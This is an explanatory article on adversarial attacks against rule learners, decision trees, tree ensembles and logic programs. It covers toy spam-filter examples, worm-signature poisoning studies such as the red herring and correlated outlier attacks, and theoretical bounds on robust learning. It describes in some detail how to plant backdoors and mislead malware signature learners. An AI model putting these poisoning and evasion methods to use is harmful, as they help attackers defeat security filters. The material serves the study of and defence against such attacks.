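# Adversarial attacks on rule learners, decision trees and logic-based classifiers

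## Symbolic learners and the ways they can be attacked

A symbolic learner is a machine learning algorithm that produces a set of explicit rules, a decision tree or a logic program instead of a network of numerical weights. Companies use large tree models to detect fraud and malware, and scientists have used learned logic programs in drug design. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a learned model err, either by tampering with its training data or by altering the inputs it classifies.

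Most research on adversarial attacks concerns neural networks, but the attacks predate the current generation of networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that by 2004 people had altered emails to get past spam filters, and dates the first known attack on training data to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. Symbolic learners are reputed to be harder to attack than networks, but whether they are depends on the kind of model, the kind of attack and how the result is measured.

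### One data set, three models

Suppose a spam filter learns from ten emails, each described by three yes/no features: whether it contains a link, whether it mentions money, and whether the sender is in the recipient's address book.

| Email | Link | Money | Known sender | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | spam |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | spam |
| 3 | yes | no | no | spam |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | spam |
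| 5 | yes | no | yes | legitimate |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | legitimate |
| 7 | no | no | yes | legitimate |
| 8 | no | yes | no | legitimate |
| 9 | no | no | no | legitimate |
| 10 | no | no | no | legitimate |

A conjunction is a rule that fires only when all its conditions hold. A simple way to learn one is to use only the spam emails and keep every condition they share. All four spam emails contain a link and come from unknown senders, but email 3 does not mention money, so the learner outputs "link and unknown sender: spam". This rule also does not flag any of the six legitimate emails, although the learner did not use them.

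A decision list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the label. In *Learning Decision Lists*, Rivest (1987) described it as a general pattern with exceptions, which come early in the list. His algorithm looks for a condition whose matching examples all have the same label, makes it the next rule, removes those examples, and repeats on the rest. If the learner always takes the condition that covers the most emails, it produces "no link: legitimate" (five emails), then "unknown sender: spam" (four), then "anything else: legitimate" (one).

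A decision tree tests one feature at a time and sends the input down the matching branch until it reaches a leaf that holds a label. Finding the best possible tree is computationally very hard, so learners build trees greedily from the top. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The learner begins with a single leaf, tries every available split, keeps the one that reduces the error most, and repeats the process within each branch until no split helps. On the ten emails, a single leaf marked "legitimate" makes four mistakes. Splitting on the link reduces that to one, while splitting on money or on the sender only reduces it to three, so the link goes at the root. Every email without a link is legitimate, so that branch stops there. Among the emails with a link, a second split on the sender separates email 5 from the spam. Practical learners often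 score splits by information gain, which measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about the label. With numerical features, the tests use thresholds, such as "more than three links?".

All three models classify every possible email in the same way. Their learners react differently to tampering, however.

### Ensembles and logic programs

A single tree is often too weak in practice, so engineers combine many into a tree ensemble. The trees of a random forest learn independently from random samples of the data and then vote. Boosted trees are trained one after another, each reducing the error left by the earlier ones. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write the prediction as a sum. The input reaches one leaf in each tree, the numbers stored at those leaves are added, and the class depends on whether the total is above zero.

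As an example, three small trees each test one feature of an email. The first contributes +1.0 if there is a link and −1.2 if there is none, the second +0.4 for an unknown sender and −1.5 for a known one, and the third +0.3 if the email mentions money and −0.2 otherwise. Email 1 scores 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.7 and is classified as spam. Without its link, it would score −0.5 and pass.

A logic program consists of facts and rules, and it reaches conclusions by deduction. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) gives the example of a rule that anyone who is a lego builder and enjoys lego is happy. Given the facts that Alice is a lego builder and enjoys lego, the program substitutes Alice into the rule, finds both conditions true and derives that she is happy. Inductive logic programming learns such rules from background facts and from positive and negative examples. It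 searches for rules that, combined with the facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. When the data is noisy, most systems look for rules that imply as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

Logic programs can express relations between things, which are awkward to represent in a table of features. For example, a rule might classify an email as spam if it contains a link and was sent by someone who is not known. Logic programs usually treat whatever they cannot prove as false, so a sender counts as unknown unless the program can prove otherwise. Adding the single fact that Bob is known therefore stops the rule from classifying any of Bob's emails as spam. In a program without negation, as Cropper and Dumančić explain, extra facts never remove a conclusion, so an attacker who could only add facts could cause unwarranted conclusions but could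 not suppress existing ones.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. If a spammer sends a message like email 1 but spells out the web address in words instead of linking to it, all three models let the message through. Forging a familiar sender has the same effect. Deleting the mention of money does nothing, because none of the models checks for it.

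Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the learner produces a worse model, or one that suits the attacker. Suppose someone with access to the stored emails inserts a mention of money into email 3. Now all the spam mentions money, so the conjunction learner adds that as a third condition. Spam that doesn't mention money then gets through.

An attacker without access to the stored data may still be able to add to it. Example injection is poisoning by adding examples, which may be correctly labelled. Suppose the attacker sends spam that contains no link and asks for a phone call, and the recipient correctly marks it as spam. Not all spam now contains a link, so the conjunction learner drops that condition, leaving the rule "unknown sender: spam". Legitimate messages from unknown senders, like emails 8, 9 and 10, now go to the junk folder. NIST calls an attack "clean-label" when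 the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. It gives malware classification as a realistic case, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus software then labels it.

Label flipping changes only the labels of existing training examples. If the attacker relabels email 5 as spam, the presence of a link separates the two classes perfectly. The tree learner then stops after one split and classifies every email with a link as spam, even if it comes from a friend or colleague.

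A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the emails could have a fourth feature, the presence of an odd word that nobody uses. The attacker could then add two emails that look like email 1 but contain the word and carry the label "legitimate". The decision-list learner inserts a new rule, "odd word: legitimate", ahead of the one that catches spam from unknown senders. Ordinary emails receive the same labels as before, so testing on them does not reveal the backdoor. To use it, the attacker must both poison the training data and put the trigger in a later message.

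### What the attacker knows and how much may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its details. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, but can often submit inputs and observe the answers. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and try that attack on the real target, which is called a transferred attack.

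Any model fails if the attacker may rewrite the input completely, so a claim of robustness needs a budget, a limit on what may change. For poisoning the budget is usually a number or share of training examples. For evasion it is usually a distance between the original input and the altered one, and four are in common use:

- L0 counts the features that changed.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes.
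- L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L-infinity is the largest single change.

If an attacker shifts only two features, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, L0 is 2, L1 is 0.7, L2 is 0.5 and L-infinity is 0.4. A small L0 budget allows large changes to a few features, while a small L-infinity budget allows slight changes to every feature.

Kantchelian and colleagues point out that for yes/no features, L1 and L2 carry the same information as L0, and L-infinity is 1 for any change. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, measured the smallest L-infinity change that altered a model's prediction, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. On six data sets with only yes/no features, ordinary trees scored exactly 0.50, because the learner puts its threshold halfway between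 0 and 1. This score is misleading as a measure of safety, because an attacker can add or remove a link in an email but can't change that feature by half. On Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails with numerical features, an ordinary tree was 92% accurate and scored 0.00 to two decimal places.

Distances also don't reflect how hard a change is for the attacker to make. Calzavara and colleagues instead list the permitted alterations, score each by difficulty, and limit the attacker's total score to a budget. If removing a link scores 1, forging a sender scores 5 and the budget is 3, the attacker can remove the link but not forge the sender.

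### Reasons to expect robustness, and reasons to doubt it

The usual attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input most increases the model's error. A tree has no useful gradient, because its output stays constant over a whole region of inputs and then jumps. This makes trees less convenient to attack, but not necessarily hard to fool. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, remark that this property, along with readability, might lead people to believe that trees are more robust, but they successfully attacked ordinary boosted trees with two other methods. One translates the trees into constraints and uses an optimisation program to find the smallest change that flips the answer. The other measures how far the input lies from the point where the answer changes and shrinks that distance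 by trial and error, which is possible because the distance usually varies smoothly even though the answer does not.

A better argument is that a tree's thresholds in effect round every number into an interval, so a change that crosses no threshold has no effect, whereas in a network many slight changes can add up. Moshkovitz and colleagues show that if examples of opposite classes always lie far enough apart, there is a tree that classifies all the training examples correctly and resists small changes to them. In the worst case, though, the tree's size grows exponentially with the number of features, making it too large for anyone to read.

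Decision trees grown in the usual way are not guaranteed to withstand small changes to their inputs. A small change in the feature tested at the root can send an input into a different subtree, where different tests determine its class. Greedy learners also don't account for how close the training examples lie to the threshold. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten points. One split classifies 80% of them correctly, but it lies so close to them that slight shifts in the points can reduce its accuracy to zero. Another split classifies only 70% correctly but keeps that accuracy under the same shifts. An ordinary learner picks the first split because it is more accurate on the original points.

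An ensemble combines the jumps in its trees' outputs. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for inputs where the output flips and then flips back as a single feature rises slightly. They trained a boosted-tree model on breast-cancer data and found a narrow range in which the predicted likelihood of malignancy fell sharply and then recovered as the cell outlines became more irregular, with everything else held fixed. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this made no medical sense. A glitch is a flaw and not yet an attack, but it shows that thresholds can create small regions of anomalous output as well as regions where the output is stable.

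Small models raise a similar tension. A short rule list has little room to fit accidents of the training data. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) links sparsity to privacy and to stability, meaning that the learned model changes little when the training data change a little, which ought to help against poisoning. The paper also proves that short rule lists are fragile under evasion. Suppose a list opens with a negative rule, has at most *l* conditions in any rule, and has its first positive rule in position *I*. An attacker who can flip *l* + *I* − 1 yes/no features in each input is then certain to do damage, and the guaranteed damage grows with the number of positive examples. If every rule has one condition, a single flip per input is enough.

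The email list fits this description, with *l* = 1 and *I* = 2. Removing the link gets all four spam emails past the filter. A single flip also makes the filter classify emails 5, 8, 9 and 10 as spam. Emails 6 and 7 need two flips, which change both of the features the model relies on.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that an operator who notices an attack can switch to a model that relies on other features, since many different small models are often about equally accurate. Switching reduces privacy, however, because each additional model that becomes known reveals more about the training data.

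A readable model can help both defenders and attackers. In a list of four rules, an alert administrator would notice the planted rule "odd word: legitimate" and delete it, but a spammer who obtains the same list learns which feature to change. Whether readability favors the defender depends largely on who sees the model and whether anyone on the defending side reads it, which few people will do for an ensemble of several hundred deep trees.

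### Robust, readable and provable

Discussions of symbolic models often conflate three properties. A model is robust if attacks within a stated budget rarely change its predictions. It is easy to inspect if a person can follow how it makes its predictions. It is easy to verify if a computer can determine in reasonable time whether an attack within the budget exists.

Moshkovitz and colleagues measured readability and robustness separately, using the number of parameters as a rough measure of readability. In their algorithm, both improved as they added noise to the training data. The link was weaker across algorithms. On a heart-disease data set, an average input change of 0.14 was enough to alter the prediction of a scoring rule with about 12 terms, while an ordinary tree with about 20 internal nodes withstood changes of up to 0.23. The scoring rule was more accurate than the tree.

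The robustness of a single tree is relatively easy to prove. Each leaf corresponds to a box of possible inputs, so a program can list every leaf the attacker could reach and check whether they all carry the same label. If they do, the program has a certificate, a proof that no attack within the budget can change that prediction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, show that the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the tree. For ensembles the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) trains ensembles in a restricted form that can be checked nearly as fast as a single tree.

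A classifier can be easy to verify without being robust. The email filter has only eight possible inputs, so anyone can check them all by hand in a minute. Doing so proves that changing one feature defeats the filter on eight of the ten emails.

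## Worm signatures: misleading a rule learner with correctly labelled examples

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, usually by exploiting a flaw in server software. A network filter can stop a worm if given a signature for it, a pattern of bytes that distinguishes the worm's messages from ordinary traffic. In the early 2000s security experts wrote signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a worm appeared. Fast worms spread much more quickly, so researchers built programs that learned signatures automatically.

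Polymorphic worms made this harder by varying each copy's appearance, for example by encrypting their code. Polygraph, a system that James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song presented in 2005, relied on the byte strings that a message must contain to trigger the flaw. These strings are the same in every copy, so a learner that finds them can catch every copy with one short rule. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed how a worm's author could defeat Polygraph without corrupting any labels.

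### How Polygraph learns a rule

Polygraph learns from sample worm messages supplied by another detector. A good detector for this runs the server software under observation and checks whether an incoming message takes control of it. This is accurate but far too slow for all the traffic on a network, so Polygraph uses the samples to learn a rule that a filter can apply quickly to everything else.

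One of Polygraph's learners produces a conjunction of all the byte strings that the worm samples share, and the filter blocks any message that contains every one of them. In the spam example, tampering with one stored email was enough to add a condition to such a rule. A worm's author doesn't need access to the stored data, because they write all the positive examples.

In a red herring attack, the attacker adds strings to the worm's messages that the worm doesn't need. If such a string occurs in every sample, the learner includes it in the rule, because nothing in the samples distinguishes it from the strings the worm needs. Copies of the worm without that string then pass the filter. Every label in the training data is correct, since each sample was a worm. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) identifies these attacks as the first indication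 that an attacker can make a classifier fail without controlling the labels, an idea that later work on clean-label poisoning took up.

### The randomized attack

In the randomized version, the author chooses α spurious strings, and each copy of the worm includes each of them with probability p. After the learner has seen s samples, any given spurious string has appeared in all of them with probability p^s. On average, αp^s spurious strings are therefore still in the rule. The filter only catches a new copy if it happens to contain every one of them, which has a probability of about p^(αp^s). The false negative rate, the share of worm messages that the filter misses, is therefore

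F(s) = 1 − p^(αp^s).

Suppose there are 400 spurious strings, each copy includes each string with probability 0.995, and the learner has seen 200 samples. A given string appears in all 200 samples with probability 0.995^200, or about 0.367, so about 147 of the 400 strings remain in the rule. A new copy contains all 147 with probability 0.995^147, or about 48%, so the filter misses 52% of the worm's messages. The exact calculation averages over the possible numbers of remaining strings instead of using the average number as the exponent, and it also gives 52%.

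The choice of p involves a trade-off. A high value keeps more spurious strings in the rule, but also makes each new copy more likely to contain them. Newsome and colleagues show that the best value for an attacker who cares about the error after s samples is e^(−1/s). The formula gives these false negative rates for 400 strings:

| Samples seen | p = 0.9 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
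| 10 | over 99.9% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 200 | about 0% | 52% | 28% |
| 500 | about 0% | 15% | 22% |

With a low p, the rule lets nearly everything through at first, but the error soon falls, while a high p causes a smaller error that lasts much longer. With the best p for a given number of samples, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−α/(es)), which depends only on α/s, the ratio of spurious strings to samples. If the learner collects twice as many samples, the attacker therefore needs twice as many spurious strings to keep the error constant.

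Newsome and colleagues also ran the attack against Polygraph's conjunction learner, using 400 two-byte strings, which they considered a conservative number. They trained the learner on varying numbers of samples and tested each signature on 1,000 new ones. The measured error rates matched the formula.

### The dropped attack

In the dropped version, every copy of the worm initially contains all the spurious strings, so the learner includes them all in the rule. The worm's author then leaves one string out of new copies. These pass the filter until the learner sees one and removes that string from the rule. The author then leaves out another string, and so on. If the learner updates after every sample, the filter misses all of the worm's messages until the learner has collected α samples, and none after that.

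This attack does more damage than the randomized one but is harder to carry out, because the worm has to detect when a new signature is in use. The timing need not be exact, since dropping a string late does the attack little harm, though dropping it too early wastes it. Slow updates help the attacker, because the defenders have to produce and distribute a new signature for each of the α strings in turn.

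### A simulated outbreak

To estimate the damage, Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that contacts random addresses among the roughly 4.3 billion on the internet. One million machines are vulnerable, and the learner monitors 1,000 addresses. On average, the worm makes about 4.3 million attempts between one sample reaching the learner and the next. In that interval it has about a 0.1% chance of contacting any particular vulnerable machine, which it infects if the message gets past the filter. While the signature is useless, the worm therefore infects about 0.1% of the remaining healthy vulnerable machines for each sample the learner receives.

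The model assumes that five samples are enough to identify the fixed strings of a polymorphic worm without red herrings. By then the worm has infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. With 400 spurious strings, the dropped attack raises this to 330,000, as expected from 400 samples at 0.1% each. The randomized attack with p = 0.999 infects almost as many, 305,000. Although the filter blocks about two thirds of the worm's messages from the start, some keep getting through over thousands of samples.

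Most of the model's assumptions favour the defenders. The slow detector recognises every worm message that reaches a monitored address, and the new signature reaches every filter instantly. The learner also keeps all its old samples. If it discarded them, an attacker could stop it from ever settling on a correct rule. The worm wastes many attempts on machines it has already infected, whereas a coordinated worm could contact each address once and leave the addresses most likely to be monitored until last. However, the model favours the worm by leaving out people who might patch or disconnect their machines during the outbreak.

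Being able to read the signature helps only a little here. An analyst who saw hundreds of two-byte strings in it might well suspect a trick, but would still have to work out which strings the worm needs, and the system was meant to avoid waiting for an analyst.

### What a few honest samples would change

Conjunctions are not inherently easy to mislead with correctly labelled examples, despite the red herring attacks. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) proves that an attacker who adds such examples can't cause any new errors if the learner outputs the most specific rule that fits the data, as Polygraph does. The result covers any class of rules in which the overlap of two rules is also in the class. Conjunctions have this property because joining two lists of conditions gives another conjunction. The added examples can only make the learned rule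 broader, and never broader than the true one.

The proof assumes that the original training data are a random sample of the inputs the rule will later face, and that the attacker can only add to them. A worm's author violates this assumption by writing all the positive examples and then changing the worm after training. A single genuine sample without the spurious strings would remove all those strings from the rule. The proof also assumes that some rule in the class classifies every input correctly. This was not true in the spam example, where an injected email without a link made the rule too broad. Legitimate emails had exactly the same features as the injected one, so no rule could separate them.

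How much an attacker can do also depends on which rule the learner chooses among those that fit the data. Blum and colleagues consider a learner that has to find an interval on a line, with positive examples inside it and negative ones outside. If the learner outputs the shortest interval that fits, an attacker gains nothing. Suppose instead that it outputs the longest one, and that every point is actually negative. The learner then labels the widest gap between training examples as positive. The attacker can make any gap the widest by adding correctly labelled negative examples everywhere else, and so can cause an error at any point not in the training data.

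### A learner that resists red herrings and fails in another way

Polygraph could also learn with naive Bayes, a statistical method that weights each string by how many times more often it occurs in worm samples than in innocuous messages. The method ignores strings that are more common in innocuous messages. The filter multiplies the weights of all the strings it finds in a message and blocks the message if the product exceeds a threshold. Polygraph sets this threshold using only the innocuous messages, so that the filter wrongly blocks no more than a fixed percentage of them.

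Neither red herring attack works on this learner. Spurious strings that never occur in ordinary traffic raise the scores of the worms that contain them, but do not change the threshold. When the worm drops one of these strings, its score falls, but the strings it needs still keep it above the threshold. This result depends on how Polygraph sets the threshold. If it instead used the highest value that catches all the training samples, which might seem more natural, the spurious strings would raise the threshold and the worm could then evade detection by dropping them.

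Newsome and colleagues found a different attack, the correlated outlier attack, that does defeat naive Bayes. The spurious strings come from ordinary traffic, where they occur together in a small share of messages. Each copy of the worm contains only some of these strings.

Suppose that ten strings occur in 5% of innocuous messages, always together, and that each copy of the worm contains three of the ten at random. Each string then occurs in 30% of the worm samples, so its weight is 0.30/0.05 = 6. An innocuous message with all ten strings scores 6^10, about 60 million. Suppose also that the strings the worm needs occur in one innocuous message out of 100,000, which gives them a combined weight of 100,000. The worm then scores 6^3 × 100,000, about 22 million, so the innocuous messages with all ten strings look more like worms than the worm does.

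The method goes wrong because it treats the ten strings as ten independent pieces of evidence, although they always appear together. The filter blocks 5% of legitimate traffic if the threshold is below 22 million and misses every worm if it is above 60 million. More samples do not help, because the proportions stay the same. With these figures, the attack works as long as the worm's essential strings occur in at least one in about 280,000 innocuous messages. The attacker has to guess how common the chosen strings are in the innocuous pool, but Newsome and colleagues found that the attack works even when the guess is quite inaccurate.

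The conjunction learner would easily handle the same worm. A string that occurs in 30% of samples has about a 0.2% chance of appearing in five samples in a row, so the spurious strings would almost certainly drop out of the rule. The two learners used the same kind of features, but each withstood the attack that defeated the other. Red herrings delay a conjunction learner, which recovers once it has seen enough samples, while correlated outliers can prevent naive Bayes from ever finding a good threshold.

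Spam filters often use naive Bayes too, and Newsome and colleagues suggest that a spammer could add words typical of a job offer letter to spam. The recipient would then have to either accept the spam or risk losing real job offers.

Hamsa, another signature system of the time, adds strings to its conjunction one at a time and stops as soon as the rule blocks few enough innocuous messages, so its rules are shorter and include fewer spurious strings than Polygraph's. With 400 spurious strings, p = 0.995 and 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of worm messages and Polygraph missed 70%. Polygraph is thus vulnerable to the randomized attack largely because it keeps every string that the samples share. Hamsa was also less vulnerable to the dropped attack, but an attacker who could slip false samples into the worm pool as well could still force it to relearn repeatedly.

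### Noise that imitates worms

In red herring attacks the labels are correct, but Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, studied what happens if the detector that collects the samples makes mistakes. Some detectors count all traffic as suspicious if it reaches a decoy machine or comes from a machine that has been probing the network. A worm can exploit this by sending a harmless fake message along with each real one, so that both end up in the worm pool.

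To handle noise, Polygraph groups similar samples into clusters and learns a separate conjunction from each. Its designers reported that it tolerated a pool with 80% ordinary noise. But the clustering is greedy, and at each step it merges the two clusters whose shared strings are rarest in innocuous traffic. Perdisci and colleagues exploited this by designing each fake to share random strings with its own companion worm, but none of the strings that the worm needs. Because the random strings are rarer than the essential ones, Polygraph tends to pair each worm with its fake and learn a rule that fits no other copy.

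The fakes also contained overlapping fragments of strings that are common in web traffic. Naive Bayes counts each fragment as separate evidence, so innocuous messages that contain one of these strings in full score very high. In one test with a single fake per worm, a threshold low enough to catch the worm also flagged 11.7% of innocuous messages, and any higher threshold missed every worm.

Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version of Polygraph, because the original was not public, and ran two sets of tests with different common strings. They counted an attack on a rule learner as successful if no rule matched the worm, and an attack on naive Bayes as successful if catching the worm meant flagging more than 1% of innocuous messages. The table gives the success rates. An "ordered conjunction" is a rule that also requires the strings to appear in a particular order.

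| Learner | First set (45 runs), one fake per worm | First set, two fakes | Second set (20 runs), one fake per worm | Second set, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Ordered conjunction | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Naive Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

With one fake per worm, half the pool is noise, much less than the 80% that Polygraph was supposed to tolerate. Tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence of tolerance of noise designed by an attacker. However, the tests were small, with only five worm samples in each pool. The attack also depends on a weak detector. Newsome and colleagues point out that a detector that checks whether a message actually takes over the server would keep the fakes out of the pool, although it would not stop red herrings.

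### How many mistakes an attacker can force

These attacks were on particular systems, but *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proved that every learner of this general type must make at least a certain number of mistakes. In its model, the learner classifies one message at a time and is then told the correct label. The true signature is a conjunction of n strings. For each string, the attacker has created decoys that the learner cannot distinguish from the real one, so there are r candidates per string and r^n possible signatures.

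An attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least n log₂ r mistakes. Suppose, for example, that one essential string is unknown and has eight candidates. The attacker sends a message containing four of the candidates and everything else the signature requires. If the learner calls the message malicious, the real string may be among the four candidates that are missing. If the learner calls it harmless, the real string may be among the four that are present. Either way the learner can be wrong, and four candidates remain. Two more messages of this kind, with two candidates and then one, bring the total to three mistakes, which is log₂ 8. Against a learner that makes random choices, the attacker can force an average of at least ½ n log₂ r mistakes.

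The number of mistakes rises steeply for learners that avoid one type of error. An attacker can force a learner that never blocks a harmless message to miss n(r − 1) malicious ones, because the learner has to require all the candidates and the attacker can remove them one by one. This is in effect the dropped red herring attack. An attacker can force a learner that never misses a malicious message to block r^n − 1 harmless ones, because each mistake may rule out only one combination. With two essential strings and eight candidates for each, the minimum is 6 mistakes in general, 14 for a learner that never blocks a harmless message and 63 for one that never misses a malicious one.

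These results help explain why Polygraph did so badly. With two essential strings and 400 decoys, there are 201 candidates for each string. An attacker can force 400 mistakes on a learner that allows no false alarms, but the minimum for learners in general is only about 15. Venkataraman and colleagues note that an existing algorithm, Winnow, which adjusts numerical weights after each mistake, comes close to the minimum, with a bound of n(log r + log n), but some of its mistakes will be false alarms.

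The bounds hold even if every label is correct and the learner can use any type of model, not only conjunctions. They do depend on two conditions. The attacker must be able to produce convincing decoys, which requires knowing roughly what features the learner uses, but not how its operators have tuned it. The true signature must also stay the same, which is why the number of mistakes is finite. A worm that could change its essential strings might mislead the learner forever.

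The bounds weaken if malicious messages have little in common with normal traffic. Suppose the signature has ten strings, and no more than five of them appear together in normal messages. If the learner only has to classify worms and normal traffic correctly, rather than every possible message, the proven minimum number of mistakes for models that add up weighted features falls from 10 log r to log r, where r is the number of candidates per string. With 201 candidates, that is about 8 mistakes instead of 76. The lower minimum indicates where learning from byte patterns might work, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular learner will achieve it.

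### Remedies

Newsome and colleagues recommended that future pattern learners have proven limits on the number of mistakes they make, and named Winnow as a candidate. More recent theory also lets the learner abstain. In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) study a stream of random examples into which an attacker inserts any number of correctly labelled ones. Abstaining counts against the learner only if the example was not inserted. For worms, the learner could abstain by passing a message to the slow detector, and ordinary traffic would be the random part of the stream.

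Blanchard and colleagues prove that a learner that knows the distribution of the ordinary examples can limit its mistakes to a multiple of d log T, where T is the length of the stream and d, the VC dimension, measures how complex the class of rules is. Such a learner abstains on at most two ordinary examples on average. For d = 10 and a million messages, their formula limits it to about 480 mistakes. If the learner doesn't know the distribution, and the attacker has to fix the inserted examples in advance, mistakes can grow much faster, in proportion to the square root of T, and abstentions in proportion to d times the square root of T. No learner can do substantially better on both counts for every class of rules.

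Another remedy is to train on samples that the attacker did not write, since even one sample without the spurious strings removes them from a conjunction. Defenders rarely have such samples in the early hours of an outbreak.

Newsome and colleagues considered the most promising options to be learners with proven limits and systems that analyse what the strings do. A program can watch a vulnerable server as a worm takes it over, identify which parts of the message caused the takeover, and ignore the rest. Red herrings have no effect on the server, so they are much less likely to end up in the signature. Such a system can also learn conditions that a list of strings cannot express, such as a minimum field length. However, each monitoring point has to run the vulnerable software, whereas a pattern learner only needs a copy of the traffic.

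## Conjunctions and decision lists: the data needed to resist evasion

A worm's author could mislead Polygraph's conjunction learner by controlling its training examples. Even with untampered training data, finding a conjunction that withstands evasion can take an enormous number of examples, as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*.

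A monotone conjunction is a rule in which every condition requires a feature to be present. Without an attacker, the number of random examples needed to learn one is proportional to n, the number of features. If an attacker may flip ρ features in each input, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with ρ.

### What counts as an error

Robust risk is the probability that an attacker can make a model err on a random input. Researchers define it in different ways, because altering an input may also change the correct answer. Let c be the true rule and h the learned one, and suppose the attacker can turn an input x into any z that differs from it in at most ρ features. Gourdeau and colleagues define robust risk as

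Pr[h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z within ρ flips of x].

They call this exact-in-the-ball robustness, where the ball is the set of inputs within the attacker's reach. The more common definition, constant-in-the-ball robustness, compares the prediction for the altered input with the correct label of the original one:

Pr[h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z within ρ flips of x].

A spammer who spells out a web address instead of linking to it is still sending spam, so the original label remains the right standard. But if a loan applicant pays off a debt, the right decision may change, and a good model's prediction should change with it. The exact definition suits that case better.

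*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) also examines a definition under which the attacker succeeds whenever the prediction changes. All three definitions agree if the model classifies every original input correctly and no permitted alteration changes the true label.

The constant and exact definitions of robust risk can differ widely for conjunctions. Suppose the true rule requires two features, and each feature is present in half of all inputs, independently of the others. The rule fires on a quarter of inputs, and flipping one feature can stop it. Another half of the inputs have exactly one of the required features, and one flip can make the rule fire on them. Under the constant definition, the true rule therefore has a robust risk of 75%, while a model that never fires has a risk of only 25%. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*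 (Gourdeau, 2023) proves that, with one flip and inputs of this kind, never firing has a lower risk under this definition than the true rule for every monotone conjunction. Under the exact definition, the true rule always has a risk of zero, but nobody can measure this risk from the training data alone because it depends on the correct labels of inputs outside that data.

### Two rules that fit the same data

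The proof of the exponential bound uses the exact definition and the uniform distribution, in which every combination of features is equally likely. Suppose the attacker can flip up to ten features, and two conjunctions, A and B, have 20 conditions each and no features in common. One of them is the true rule, but the learner doesn't know which.

A random input satisfies A with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million, and satisfies B with the same probability. The probability that none of m examples satisfies either rule is (1 − 2^(−20))^(2m), which is at least one half for m up to about 363,000. A training set of up to that size therefore has at least an even chance of containing only negative examples, which fit both rules equally well.

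Without an attacker this hardly matters, because if B is the true rule, a model that never fires is wrong on only one random input in a million. But 59% of random inputs already meet at least ten of B's 20 conditions, and the attacker can make B fire on these by flipping the features that don't match. The model that never fires therefore has a robust risk of 59%.

No other model can solve the problem. Wherever A and B disagree, any model contradicts one of them, so its robust risk if A is true and its robust risk if B is true add up to at least the robust risk of A measured against B. Gourdeau and colleagues show that the robust risk of A against B exceeds 5/12. The examples fit both rules at least half the time, so the model's robust risk, averaged over the samples and the two possible true rules, is at least ½ × ½ × 5/12 = 5/48, or about 10%.

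Each additional flip makes the rules in the proof two conditions longer and multiplies the number of examples by about four. The number is about 350 with five flips and about 370 million with 15. The general lower bound for ρ flips is 2^(κρ), for any κ below 2 and large enough ρ. This bound grows faster than the ordinary requirement once the attacker has more than about ½ log₂ n flips, which is five flips for 1,000 features.

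### Which rules are hard

The proof only guarantees that some true rule defeats the learner. How long that rule is matters a great deal, as these figures for an attacker with ten flips show:

| Conditions in the true rule | Random inputs that satisfy it | Inputs that satisfy it after at most ten flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 100% |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 59% |
| 30 | 1 in 1 billion | 5% |
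| 40 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.1% |

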